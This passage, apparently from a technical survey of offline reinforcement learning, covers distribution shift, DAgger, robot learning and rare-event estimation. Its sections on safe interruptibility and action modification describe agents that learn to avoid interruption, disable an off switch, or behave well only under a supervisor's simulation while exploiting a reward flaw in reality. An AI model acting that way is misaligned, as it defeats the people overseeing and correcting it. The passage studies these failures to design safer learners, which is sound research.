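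Imitation and reward-based learning differ most clearly when the log contains mistakes. Imitation copies the mistakes, and its error bound includes a term, (C − 1)H/2, that doesn't shrink as the log grows. A learner that uses rewards can learn from the mistakes how to avoid or recover from them. If the log covers the situations the best policy would meet, the reward-based learner's error bound grows with the square root of the horizon, while imitation's grows in proportion to the horizon even with expert data.

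The experiments included three simulated robot-arm tasks. The table shows success rates with equal amounts of expert and noisy data. The noisy logs included failed attempts by a scripted expert.

| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL before tuning, expert data | CQL after tuning, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
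| Pick, place, open, grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

CQL did far better with noisy data than with expert data, so a log that includes failures may be more useful than one with only perfect demonstrations. But before tuning, CQL was no better than imitation overall. The tuning used only the log and consisted mainly of adjusting the network based on how the value estimates changed during training. On a door-opening task with human demonstrations, imitation succeeded 86% of the time and tuned CQL 79%, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

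### Limits that no algorithm can avoid

The error bound above grows with the number of states, which is enormous for a robot or a language model, so a learner has to generalise from logged states to new ones. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) asked whether good features and good coverage make this possible with a reasonable amount of data.

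Wang and colleagues assume that d features describe each state and action, that every policy's true value function is a weighted sum of those features, and that the log covers all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. Under these seemingly favorable assumptions, ordinary regression would need a modest number of samples if there were only one decision. They prove that with H decisions, any algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of samples proportional to at least (d/2)^H to estimate even one policy's value roughly.

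The proof constructs an environment in which errors compound. Each stage has d/2 ordinary states, which appear in the log, and one special state, which doesn't. The special state's features combine those of the ordinary states, so the learner can work out its value from theirs. But this calculation multiplies any error by √(d/2), and the learner has to repeat it at every stage.

With 20 features and ten decisions, each stage multiplies the error by about 3.2, so all ten together multiply it by 100,000. The only informative rewards in the log arrive at the last stage and are either 1 or −1. If their average is 0, the policy is worth 0, but if their average is 0.00001, the policy is worth 1. Telling these two cases apart takes on the order of ten billion samples.

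The result also applies to learning a policy. Suppose the first decision is between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering this environment. The learner can't choose well without knowing whether the environment is worth 0 or 1.

The special states are missing from the log, but better coverage of states isn't enough to solve the problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021) proves that even if the log covers states and actions well and the learner's set of possible value functions includes the correct one, the number of samples needed can grow with the number of states, even with only three decisions.

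These are worst cases, and they don't imply that every long task is hopeless. Wang and colleagues describe two conditions that avoid them. The log can come from a policy close enough to the target policy that errors don't multiply much, or the features can be rich enough to represent every intermediate target as well as the final value function. Developers can work towards the first condition by choosing what to log, but the second is difficult to check for a neural network.

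### Dreamer 4

A learner can also use a log to build a simulator and then practise inside it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) took this approach in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* with Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft. The goal was to obtain a diamond, which requires gathering materials and making a series of tools. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

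The researchers used 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They first trained a world model, a network that predicts the next video frames from earlier frames and actions. They then trained a policy to imitate players and a reward model to recognise when the agent had completed one of 20 tasks. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model, starting from recorded situations. This is on-policy learning within the simulation, but it counts as offline because the agent never acts in the real game during training.

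A world model can also be wrong about actions that players rarely took, and a policy could learn to exploit its errors. In the last stage, Hafner and colleagues therefore penalised the policy for moving away from the imitation policy, much as BCQ keeps its actions close to the log. To check the world model, they had a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. But the model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

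In 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a model already trained on a large amount of text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent trained on 270,000 hours of online video, rarely got beyond making sticks.

Practicing in the world model made the agent better than the imitation policy it started from, especially on harder items. This is good evidence that the gain came from reinforcement learning and not only from a better network. However, the agent had help from a fixed sequence of prompts that specified which task to attempt next.

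Hafner and colleagues describe Dreamer 4 as the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from offline data alone. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version that needed no human data but learned by playing the game. All the Dreamer agents in that study found diamonds within 100 million steps, while none of the competing methods found any. Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can learn a very long task from a log instead of by playing, but its 0.7% success rate is far too low for an agent that people need to rely on.

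## Correcting distribution shift

The offline methods in the previous section cope with distribution shift by staying close to the logged data, which prevents some mistakes but also restricts what a system can learn. Developers can instead make the training data more like the situations the system will meet. If the world has changed since the data was logged, giving some existing examples more weight may be enough. If the system's own actions take it into unfamiliar states, it usually needs new examples from those states.

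### Weighting examples by their frequency in use

The coding assistant's log comes mostly from people who build websites in Python, but many of its current users write firmware in C. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed a correction for this kind of input shift, which he called covariate shift. It assumes that the inputs, x, change in frequency while the right answer, y, for each input stays the same. The learner then minimises a weighted training error:

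(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where w(x) = p_use(x) / p_log(x)

This is importance weighting again, but with the probabilities of inputs instead of actions.

Suppose the developers want to predict how often an edit will run without errors the first time. The true rates are 90% for Python and 50% for C. Python makes up 80% of the log but only 40% of current requests, and C makes up the rest of each, so each Python example gets a weight of 0.5 and each C example a weight of 3. A model that makes the same prediction for every request would predict 82% without the weights. With them, it would predict 66%, which is the correct overall rate for current users.

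A model that can tell the two languages apart would predict 90% and 50% with or without weighting. Weighting would then only add noise, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. The correction is therefore most useful when a model is too simple to be accurate on all inputs and has to trade accuracy on some for accuracy on others.

The developers can estimate the weights without knowing any right answers. They train a classifier on equal numbers of old and current requests to predict which group each request came from. If the classifier gives C requests a 75% chance of being current, their weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. But if the log contained no C requests, no weight could correct for their absence.

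Weighting also fails when the right answer has changed. Suppose better tools have raised the first-time success rate for C from 50% to 80%, so the correct overall figure for current users is 84%. The weighted prediction is still 66%, further off than the unweighted 82%, because the weights give more influence to outdated examples. The requests look the same as before, so the developers would have to collect new outcomes to detect the change.

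### Why the weights can fade in large networks

In a large network, even correct weights may make little difference. Byrd and Lipton tested weighting across several architectures, tasks and datasets in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). The weights had a significant effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, the results were indistinguishable from training without weights for most of the weight ratios tested, which went up to 256 to 1.

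The usual loss function for classification helps to explain this. Let m be an example's margin, which measures how firmly the network puts it in the correct class. When m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), so an example with weight w has a loss of

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. That is a large change when margins are around 1. But if the network can classify every training example correctly, further training keeps increasing the margins, and a difference of 5.5 matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this formally in terms of margins and the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach.

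L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, limits how far the margins grow and restores some of the importance weights' effect. Dropout, another common regulariser, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not restore it. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the size of the restored effect depends on settings unrelated to the importance weights. A developer who gives C examples a weight of 3 therefore can't be sure how much extra influence they will have.

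This explanation applies only when the network fits every example. If identical requests sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, or if training stops early, the weights can still affect the result.

### How imitation errors compound

Reweighting can't add states that the log lacks, and a learner that copies an expert can reach such states through its own mistakes. The opening section gave two bounds on the learner's expected number of mistakes over H decisions. This number can grow as H²ε if the learner trains only on the expert's states, but only as Hε if it also gets correct labels in the states it reaches itself.

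The first result comes from adding up what each mistake could cost. Suppose the learner errs with probability at most ε in states the expert would visit. The probability that its first mistake comes at decision t is then at most ε. In the worst case, that mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every remaining decision wrong, making H − t + 1 mistakes in all. Summing over the possible times of the first mistake gives

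expected mistakes ≤ Σ ε(H − t + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

For a 1% error rate and 100 decisions, this bound is 50.5 mistakes. It is somewhat too high because the first mistake can happen only once. A learner that never recovered would make 37 mistakes on average, since 63% of its episodes would contain at least one. A learner whose error rate stayed at 1% in every state it reached would average one mistake.

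| Decisions | Bound | Learner that never recovers | 1% error rate in every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 37 | 1 |

Most real tasks fall in between. If each slip led to five wrong decisions before the learner returned to familiar states, it would make about five mistakes in 100 decisions. The total would again grow in proportion to the number of decisions, so teaching a system to recover can be as valuable as making its first mistake less likely.

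### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", asks the expert to label the states that the learner reaches. They introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) summarises one round in steps like these:

1. **Act.** The expert chooses each action with probability β and the learner chooses it otherwise. Developers usually reduce β from round to round.
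2. **Label.** The expert gives the action they would have taken in every state visited.
3. **Combine.** The new examples join those from all earlier rounds.
4. **Retrain.** The learner fits a new policy to the whole collection.

For the coding assistant, the expert might be an experienced engineer. If the assistant edits the wrong file, the engineer labels the resulting state with "undo the edit". The engineer rarely edits the wrong file, so the engineer's own sessions would contain few examples of this correction. By contrast, OpenAI's replay test, described earlier, used states from an old policy and actions from a new one.

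Each new policy reaches somewhat different states, so one round may not be enough. Suppose a single policy could match the expert's labels across the whole collection with an error rate of ε. Then, over many rounds, the average error of the successive policies, each measured in the states it reached itself, approaches ε or less. At least one of them must have an error rate of at most about ε, so its expected number of mistakes is at most about Hε.

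This bound limits the number of mistakes but not their consequences. An assistant that makes one mistake per session could still delete a user's unsaved work, and knowing the right next step wouldn't bring it back. The linear bound is most reassuring when the expert could easily undo a mistake.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. The expert was a person for steering in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, and a near-optimal planning program for Super Mario Bros. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches on both. An automated expert can easily label every state, but a person may struggle to say exactly how they would have moved a robot's arm at each moment. In a variant called human-gated DAgger, a person watches and takes control when something goes wrong, and the system records what they do. A later section covers a version for language models in which a stronger model does the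 labelling.

### Adding perturbed situations

Developers can also create unfamiliar states by altering the log, without running the learner. An early example is ChauffeurNet, a driving model that Waymo researchers Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale described in 2018. They found that imitation alone was not enough for complex driving, even with 30 million examples, so they took recorded drives, moved the car off its path partway through, and fitted a smooth route back. Because the car hit something or left the road in some of the altered drives, they added separate penalties for those events instead of having the model imitate everything.

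The same approach could work for the coding assistant. Its developers could take a successful session, insert a bug halfway through, and label the next action as removing it. They would know the right answer because they had created the problem themselves. (The next section describes a similar way of training language models to recover after harmful text.)

Whoever inserts the errors has to guess which mistakes the learner will make. Inserted typing errors won't teach the assistant to recover from misunderstanding a request. DAgger uses the learner's real mistakes, but the learner has to make them first, which may be unacceptable in a moving car.

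### Learning from demonstrations, attempts and takeovers

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot system that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human takeovers. The system, from the American company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its training method, RECAP, begins with offline learning on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. The model then trains on demonstrations of one task and practices it over one or more rounds.

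In each round, the robot attempts the task and people judge whether it succeeded. An operator watches some of the attempts and can take over. A second network then learns to estimate values from all the data for that task. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large penalty for failing. On a task the robot always completes, a state's value is therefore minus the expected number of steps left.

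This value network learns from complete recorded returns, without bootstrapping, so it avoids the accumulation of errors described earlier. But it estimates the value of the mixture of people and older policies that produced the data, rather than that of the best policy the data could support. Amin and colleagues accept this limitation because they found the estimator simple and highly reliable.

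The next step is to compute the advantage of each action, which measures whether things went better or worse than expected over the following N steps:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(state after N steps) − V(current state)

Suppose a robot folding a shirt is expected to need 100 more steps, so V is −100. Fifty steps later, V is −30. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations. If V were −80 after those fifty steps, the advantage would be −30.

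RECAP labels an action positive if its advantage is above a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. The policy learns to imitate all the data, with this label as an extra input. When the robot works, the developers set the label to positive. By Bayes' rule, this scales each action's probability in proportion to the fraction of its labels that were positive. Suppose the robot used one grip in 90% of the recorded attempts and another in the remaining 10%. If 30% of the first grip's labels and 90% of the second's were positive, the policy would choose the second grip 0.09/(0.27 + 0.09) = 25% of the time.

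This approach needs no propensities, which are hard to get from models that generate continuous movements in this way. Like IQL, it moves only gradually towards a good but rare action. Repeating the rounds gives it new actions to learn from.

Amin and colleagues always label human takeovers as positive, because they assume the operator's actions are good. But they say takeovers alone probably can't fix every problem, because taking control disrupts the task, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. They use takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it hasn't found, and they use the robot's own attempts to refine the details.

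Practice roughly halved the model's failure rate on the two hardest tasks (making espresso and folding varied laundry) and more than doubled its successes per hour, compared with its performance after training on demonstrations of the task. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, and the robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

Two other tasks show how much practice this took:

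| Task | Data per round | Change in successes per hour after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no takeovers | about 50% more |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 attempts alone and 360 with takeovers | about twice as many |

The T-shirt result shows that the method can improve a policy without any corrections. Amin and colleagues trained policies with two alternative methods on the same T-shirt data, and both did much worse, which suggests that the gain didn't come only from more data. Box assembly became slower after the first round before improving in the second.

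The developers also ran a test with a shirt deliberately laid out so that the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without takeovers or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. As with ChauffeurNet, the developers chose the unusual situation, but here the robot had to find the correction itself. The test used a single orange T-shirt, so it doesn't show that the robot could handle other awkward positions.

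The system still needs people to judge outcomes, reset the scene and sometimes take over. It also updates between batches of attempts instead of continuously, mainly for convenience. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that updating in batches lets developers test each new policy independently before it collects more data.

A successor followed in April 2026. According to Physical Intelligence's own results in *π0.7* (2026), a single general model now matches versions fine-tuned for particular tasks, and it can make a new kind of robot fold laundry without laundry data from that robot. In October the company began a trial service, announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), that lets customers fine-tune its latest models on their own robots' data. Nakamura explains in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* (2026) that customers can use their robots' failures to decide what to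 record next. If a robot keeps failing to grasp clothes, they can add demonstrations of grasping. This resembles DAgger, except that people choose which of the robot's mistakes to address with new examples.

### What a learner infers from an override

RECAP treats a takeover as an example to copy, but other learning rules can ignore it or treat it as something to avoid. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. If we ignore how long each job takes, these shutdowns lower the average reward for an outdoor trip to 0.5, so a robot that simply maximises reward would learn to stay inside. The person wanted to protect the robot from rain without discouraging it from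 going out.

They call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again. In state s, an interruptible agent follows the mixture

θ · I(s) · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s)

where π_INT is the policy the agent must follow when interrupted. I(s), a number between 0 and 1, is a built-in rule for whether an interruption should start in that state, and θ is an upper limit on the probability that one does. Both belong to the agent, so θ · I(s) is the chance that it switches to π_INT once someone has pressed the stop button, not the chance that someone presses it. Because the agent has to learn about π from data that this mixture produced, the problem is off-policy.

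An example from the paper shows why the update rule matters. In the first of two states, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state, where it can earn another 1. In the second state, a person sometimes interrupts the agent and forces an action that earns 0. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, moving on is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the person interrupts at least half the time, moving on is worth less than 1.75, which is below the value of staying.

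SARSA's target includes the action that actually follows, even if a person forced it. SARSA therefore learns the lower value and stays in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it. Q-learning's target uses the best available next action, so it keeps the value of 2. When a person forces an action, Q-learning uses the poor reward to update only the value of that action. Orseau and Armstrong also repair SARSA by drawing the next action in the target from the agent's own policy, whatever the person made the agent do.

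The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. A person who always prevented some action would break this last condition, so θ has to start below 1 and approach it slowly. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − 1/ln(t) after t steps. With this schedule, the agent would still ignore about 7% of the interruptions it should obey after a million steps, which would be unacceptable for an emergency stop.

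Safe interruptibility also has a drawback even when the theorem applies. An agent that ignores interruptions learns nothing about why they happened. If its reward function is wrong, it will keep attempting the same harmful action and people will have to keep stopping it. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct. They also note that an agent should prepare for some interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, instead of acting as if they won't happen.

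El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when several agents learn together, one agent can also learn from another's interruptions.

### When the action taken differs from the action chosen

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the analysis to any case where the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose, for example because of a safety filter, a human override or a damaged motor. They find that whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy doesn't determine how it responds. "Virtual" SARSA, which draws the next action in its target from its own policy, is on-policy but ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. "Empirical" SARSA, which uses the action that was carried out, learns to avoid states where overrides are likely.

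They tested four algorithms on a task with a flaw in its reward. In a simulation, an agent could complete the task honestly for 0 points or exploit the flaw for 1. In reality, honest completion earned 2 points and exploiting the flaw earned 3. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor simulated its policy. If the simulated policy exploited the flaw, the supervisor aborted the real task with a penalty of 3 points.

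The algorithms also ran on a task with an off switch that the agent could disable, and on another with a bottle of whisky. Drinking the whisky earned a small reward but made the agent's later actions partly random.

| Algorithm | Task with the flawed reward | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Tries to exploit reality and gets caught | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | Tries to exploit reality and gets caught | No | Yes |
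| Empirical SARSA | Exploits only the simulation | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves in simulation, exploits reality | Yes | No |

Each algorithm gave the same result on the flawed task in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, found the policy with the highest reward, but it hid its exploitation of the flaw from the supervisor. Q-learning earned much less, but Langlois and Everitt call its behaviour arguably preferable because it made the flaw obvious.

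The whisky task shows that a learner that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself. Developers can sometimes get the right behavior in both the whisky and off-switch tasks by choosing which action to record. If they record the action the drunk agent intended instead of the random one it took, the learner treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. For the off switch, they would record the action the agent actually took.

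### Where the guarantees fail in deep networks

These proofs assume that the learner stores a separate value for every state and action. Q-learning with a neural network has no general guarantee of settling on the right values. Interruptions also affect which states appear in the training data, so they can change what the network learns even if the update target ignores them.

Trying every action infinitely often is also unrealistic when an override exists to prevent some actions. If an operator always stops a robot before it touches a hot surface, the log contains no example of what happens when the robot touches it. If the network overestimates the value of touching the surface, the robot may keep trying and depend on the operator to intervene.

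Many modern systems don't use one-step Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly could be made safely interruptible. If such a method credits each action with all the reward that follows, an action that leads to an interruption that reduces reward will become less likely. This can happen even if the learner has no representation of the person or the off switch.

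RECAP's value network could have the opposite problem because it also learns from complete episodes. Suppose a robot drops part of the espresso machine, an operator picks it up, and the attempt counts as a success. The recorded return then makes the drop look like a short delay, although it would have ruined the attempt without the operator. Penalising every takeover would correct this but also reward the robot for avoiding takeovers, whether by doing the task better or by making its mistakes harder to notice.

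## Learning from rare events

A log can cover ordinary sessions well and contain nothing about the event that matters most. Suppose that once in 10,000 sessions, the coding assistant's connection drops while it is saving its changes, corrupting the user's project. A log of 10,000 sessions has a 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 37% chance of containing no such session. Logs of this size contain one on average, with a standard deviation of about one, so an estimate of the event's frequency has a relative error of about 100%.

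Now suppose the developers build a simulator in which the connection drops in 10% of sessions. Each simulated drop gets an importance weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. In 10,000 simulated sessions, the connection will drop about 1,000 times, give or take 30, so the relative error falls to about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about 11 million sessions to do as well.

A rare event can dominate a policy's value. If one session in 10,000 corrupts a project, which counts as −5,000, and all other sessions average 0.62, the policy is worth about 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12 per session. But about 37% of ordinary logs of 10,000 sessions would contain no corrupted project and give an estimate of 0.62. Another 37% would contain one and give 0.12, and the rest would contain two or more and give −0.38 or lower.

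The calculation works only if the developers know the true rate. If the connection actually drops once in 5,000 sessions, the estimated loss will be half the true loss, however many sessions they simulate. The simulator must also reproduce what happens after a drop. Using the same weight for every policy assumes that drops don't depend on what the assistant does. If saving larger files makes a drop more likely, the estimate will understate the risk of a policy that saves larger files.

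### Changing the event rate in a simulator

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, built a learning algorithm around this idea. Let ε be the true probability of a rare event at each step and ε̂ the probability in the simulator. The learner multiplies its usual update target, r + γV(s′), by

w = ε/ε̂ after a rare event, and w = (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) otherwise

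Here the policy stays the same, and the weights correct for a difference between two environments rather than between two policies, as in earlier sections.

The algorithm also chooses the simulated rate. It keeps running estimates of how much rare events contribute to a state's value, T, and how much everything else contributes, U, and sets

ε̂ = |T| / (|T| + |U|)

For the coding assistant, T is −0.5 and U is 0.62, so the simulator should drop the connection in about 45% of sessions. With 10,000 sessions, dropping it at this rate reduces the standard error of the policy's estimated value from 0.50 to 0.013.

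Frank and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities. Each link failed about once in four years, and any failure cut off part of the network and led to large penalties. The algorithm learned to simulate each link failing about every 54 days, and its value estimates settled quickly. Ordinary temporal-difference learning, the family of bootstrapping methods that includes SARSA, needed much longer runs to reach the same estimates. The algorithm only evaluated a fixed policy for building the network and did not search for a better one.

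Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) extended the approach to improving a policy. Their method learns which rare events to oversample, and they call this "off-environment" learning, by analogy with off-policy learning. They report that the method greatly outperformed existing policy-gradient methods on tasks with important rare events.

Developers without a simulator can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare event more accurately by using more of an ordinary log. Suppose 1% of simple requests lead to a stalled session, and 1% of stalled sessions end with the assistant deleting the user's files. A log of 10,000 simple requests would contain about one deletion. But if the same log also contains 5,000 stalled sessions that began with complicated requests, about 50 of those will have ended in a deletion. A bootstrapping method learns the value of a stalled session from all of them, which reduces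 the relative error in the estimated deletion rate for simple requests from about 100% to about 17%. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that this kind of gain can be very large when the number of states is finite. The gain depends on stalled sessions being equally likely to end in a deletion however they began.

### Replaying surprising transitions more often

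Once a rare event is in a replay buffer, a learner can choose how often to train on it. Uniform sampling gives a disaster no more attention than any routine step. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, instead sample transitions according to how wrong the learner's last prediction about them was. The probability of choosing transition i is

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α, where pᵢ = |δᵢ| + a small constant

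Here δᵢ is the one-step error, as in Retrace. The constant ensures that every transition can be sampled, and α sets how strongly the error affects sampling, with α = 0 giving uniform sampling.

Suppose a buffer holds 10,000 transitions, one with an error of 1 and the rest with errors of 0.01. With α = 0.6, one of the settings from the paper, the learner picks the high-error transition about once in 630 draws, compared with once in 10,000 under uniform sampling.

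Without a correction, the learner would then behave as if the event were about 16 times more common than it is. Schaul and colleagues therefore scale each update by an importance weight,

wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. (They also divide by the largest weight, so that weights only ever shrink an update.) With β = 1 the surprising transition has a weight of 0.063, which cancels the extra sampling. The learner takes many small steps on that transition instead of a few large ones, which is helpful in itself because large steps can disrupt a neural network. Schaul and colleagues start with a smaller β and raise it to 1 by the end of training, on the grounds that bias matters most when the estimates are close to settling. At their starting value of 0.4, the surprising transition has about five times its normal influence.

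Prioritised replay improved DQN's score on 41 of 49 Atari games and raised its median score from 48% to 106% of human level. Adding it to double Q-learning raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128% and made learning about twice as fast.

A smaller experiment by Schaul and colleagues is closer to the problem of rare events. They removed 99% of the training examples of the digits 0 to 4 from a standard set of handwritten digits. A learner using prioritised sampling had no information about which digits were scarce, yet it came close to the accuracy of one that gave the scarce digits 100 times more weight. It did so because errors on scarce digits shrink more slowly, so prioritised sampling keeps selecting those examples.

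However, a large error doesn't always mean there is more to learn. If an action's reward is random, the error stays large however often the learner replays the action, so the learner wastes updates on noise. The paper acknowledges this weakness, but the games in its tests were nearly deterministic. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies prioritised replay to language models, where the age of a sample is a further problem, covered in the next section.

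### Forgetting a disaster that no longer happens

A learner that avoids a disaster stops producing examples of it. If its buffer holds the latest million transitions, every example will be gone a million steps later. As the network trains on other states, its value estimates for the dangerous ones can then drift upwards, because the buffer has no examples left to correct them. The policy may then return to the danger and have to learn about it again.

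In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) tested DQN on a simple game. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The best policy is to move up when below a certain height and down when above it. DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving up. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, DQN eventually failed at a constant rate.

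A very large penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the penalty is deleted from the buffer along with the transition that contains it. Keeping every transition isn't enough either. If a learner had 100 accidents in its first million steps and none in the next 99 million, accidents would make up only one in a million of its training examples.

The proposed remedy is a second network, the fear model F, which predicts whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the states just before it go into a permanent danger buffer. Earlier states and those from safe episodes go into another. The fear model always trains on equal numbers from both, so successful avoidance doesn't dilute its examples. Q-learning then uses the target

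y = r + γ max Q(s′,·) − λF(s′)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Because half of the fear model's training examples come from dangerous moments, which are much rarer in practice, its output will usually overstate the real risk. It works better as a warning than as a forecast.

On the hill, every learner with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, when the fear model flagged danger only in the last five moves before a fall, the pole was already certain to fall, so Lipton and colleagues extended the range to 20 moves. On three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, adding the fear model always increased reward, but on Seaquest the learner lost lives about as often as before.

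Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often, without a fear model, and found no improvement over DQN. Prioritised replay can speed up learning from a catastrophe that is still in the buffer, but these results suggest that it shouldn't be the only safeguard against forgetting catastrophes.

The fear penalty can also lower average reward. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear model, the loss is at most λ times the probability that the best policy is in a danger state. If λ is 0.5 and the best policy spends 1% of its time in danger states, the loss is at most 0.005. The guarantee is much weaker for tasks that can't be done without entering danger states. A car overtaking a cyclist is always a few moves from a collision, and with a strong enough penalty, it would learn not to overtake at all.

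### Finding a strong agent's failures with weaker ones

A well-trained agent may fail so rarely that its developers can't collect enough failures to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that, after about 300,000 training episodes, fell about once every 110,000 episodes. Testing it on another 300,000 random episodes would still have a more than 5% chance of finding no falls.

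Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, and the training records showed when they fell. Uesato and colleagues used those records to train a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting position and the agent's stage of training. To find a failure, they drew many starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

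| Task | Random testing | Guided testing | Typical saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 3,100 times |

The figures are medians over five agents. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Repeating the starting positions that had caused falls during training was less reliable. It usually found a humanoid failure about ten times faster than random testing, but one agent had learned to handle all of those positions and still failed from others.

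Measuring how often an agent fails is harder than finding one failure, because the test must sample every kind of failure. If f(x) is the predicted probability of failure from starting position x, and p(x) is how often that position naturally occurs, the most efficient test samples positions in proportion to p(x)·√f(x) and then reweights the results. Suppose 1% of positions are hard, with a failure rate of 1 in 100, and the rest are easy, with a failure rate of 1 in a million. This method runs about half the tests on each group, while sampling in proportion to p(x)·f(x) would run 99% of them on the hard positions. The square-root version needs about a twenty-fifth as many episodes as random testing to estimate the failure rate with the same precision.

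In the experiments, guided testing needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence. These reductions were smaller than those for finding a single failure.

The approach assumes that the weak agents fail in ways related to the strong agent's failures. The predictor needs to rank the right positions as risky, but it doesn't need to get the overall rate right, since multiplying every prediction by ten would change neither the search nor the estimate. Suppose another 1% of positions also cause failure 1 time in 100, but only for the strong agent, and the predictor rates them as easy. About 5 tests in 1,000 would then start from these positions, with a 95% chance of no failures. The developers would see about five failures of the kind the weak agents share, and would probably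 report half of the true risk.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that assigns more risk to positions unlike any in its training data.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Developers can vary a language model's input, although the model has no simple starting position to vary. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often a random input makes a model output a particular token next, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They ran three small models, with one, two and four layers, on more than four billion inputs of each kind to get the true probabilities. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually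 never produce the token.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They sample inputs that are more likely to produce the target output, then reweight them to estimate the target's probability under the original input distribution. The first method raises the probability of tokens that tend to favour the target, treating each position separately. It can miss targets that depend on a combination of tokens, such as one that appears only when the last two tokens match. The second can find such combinations because it changes one token at a time, moving towards inputs that give the target a higher score.

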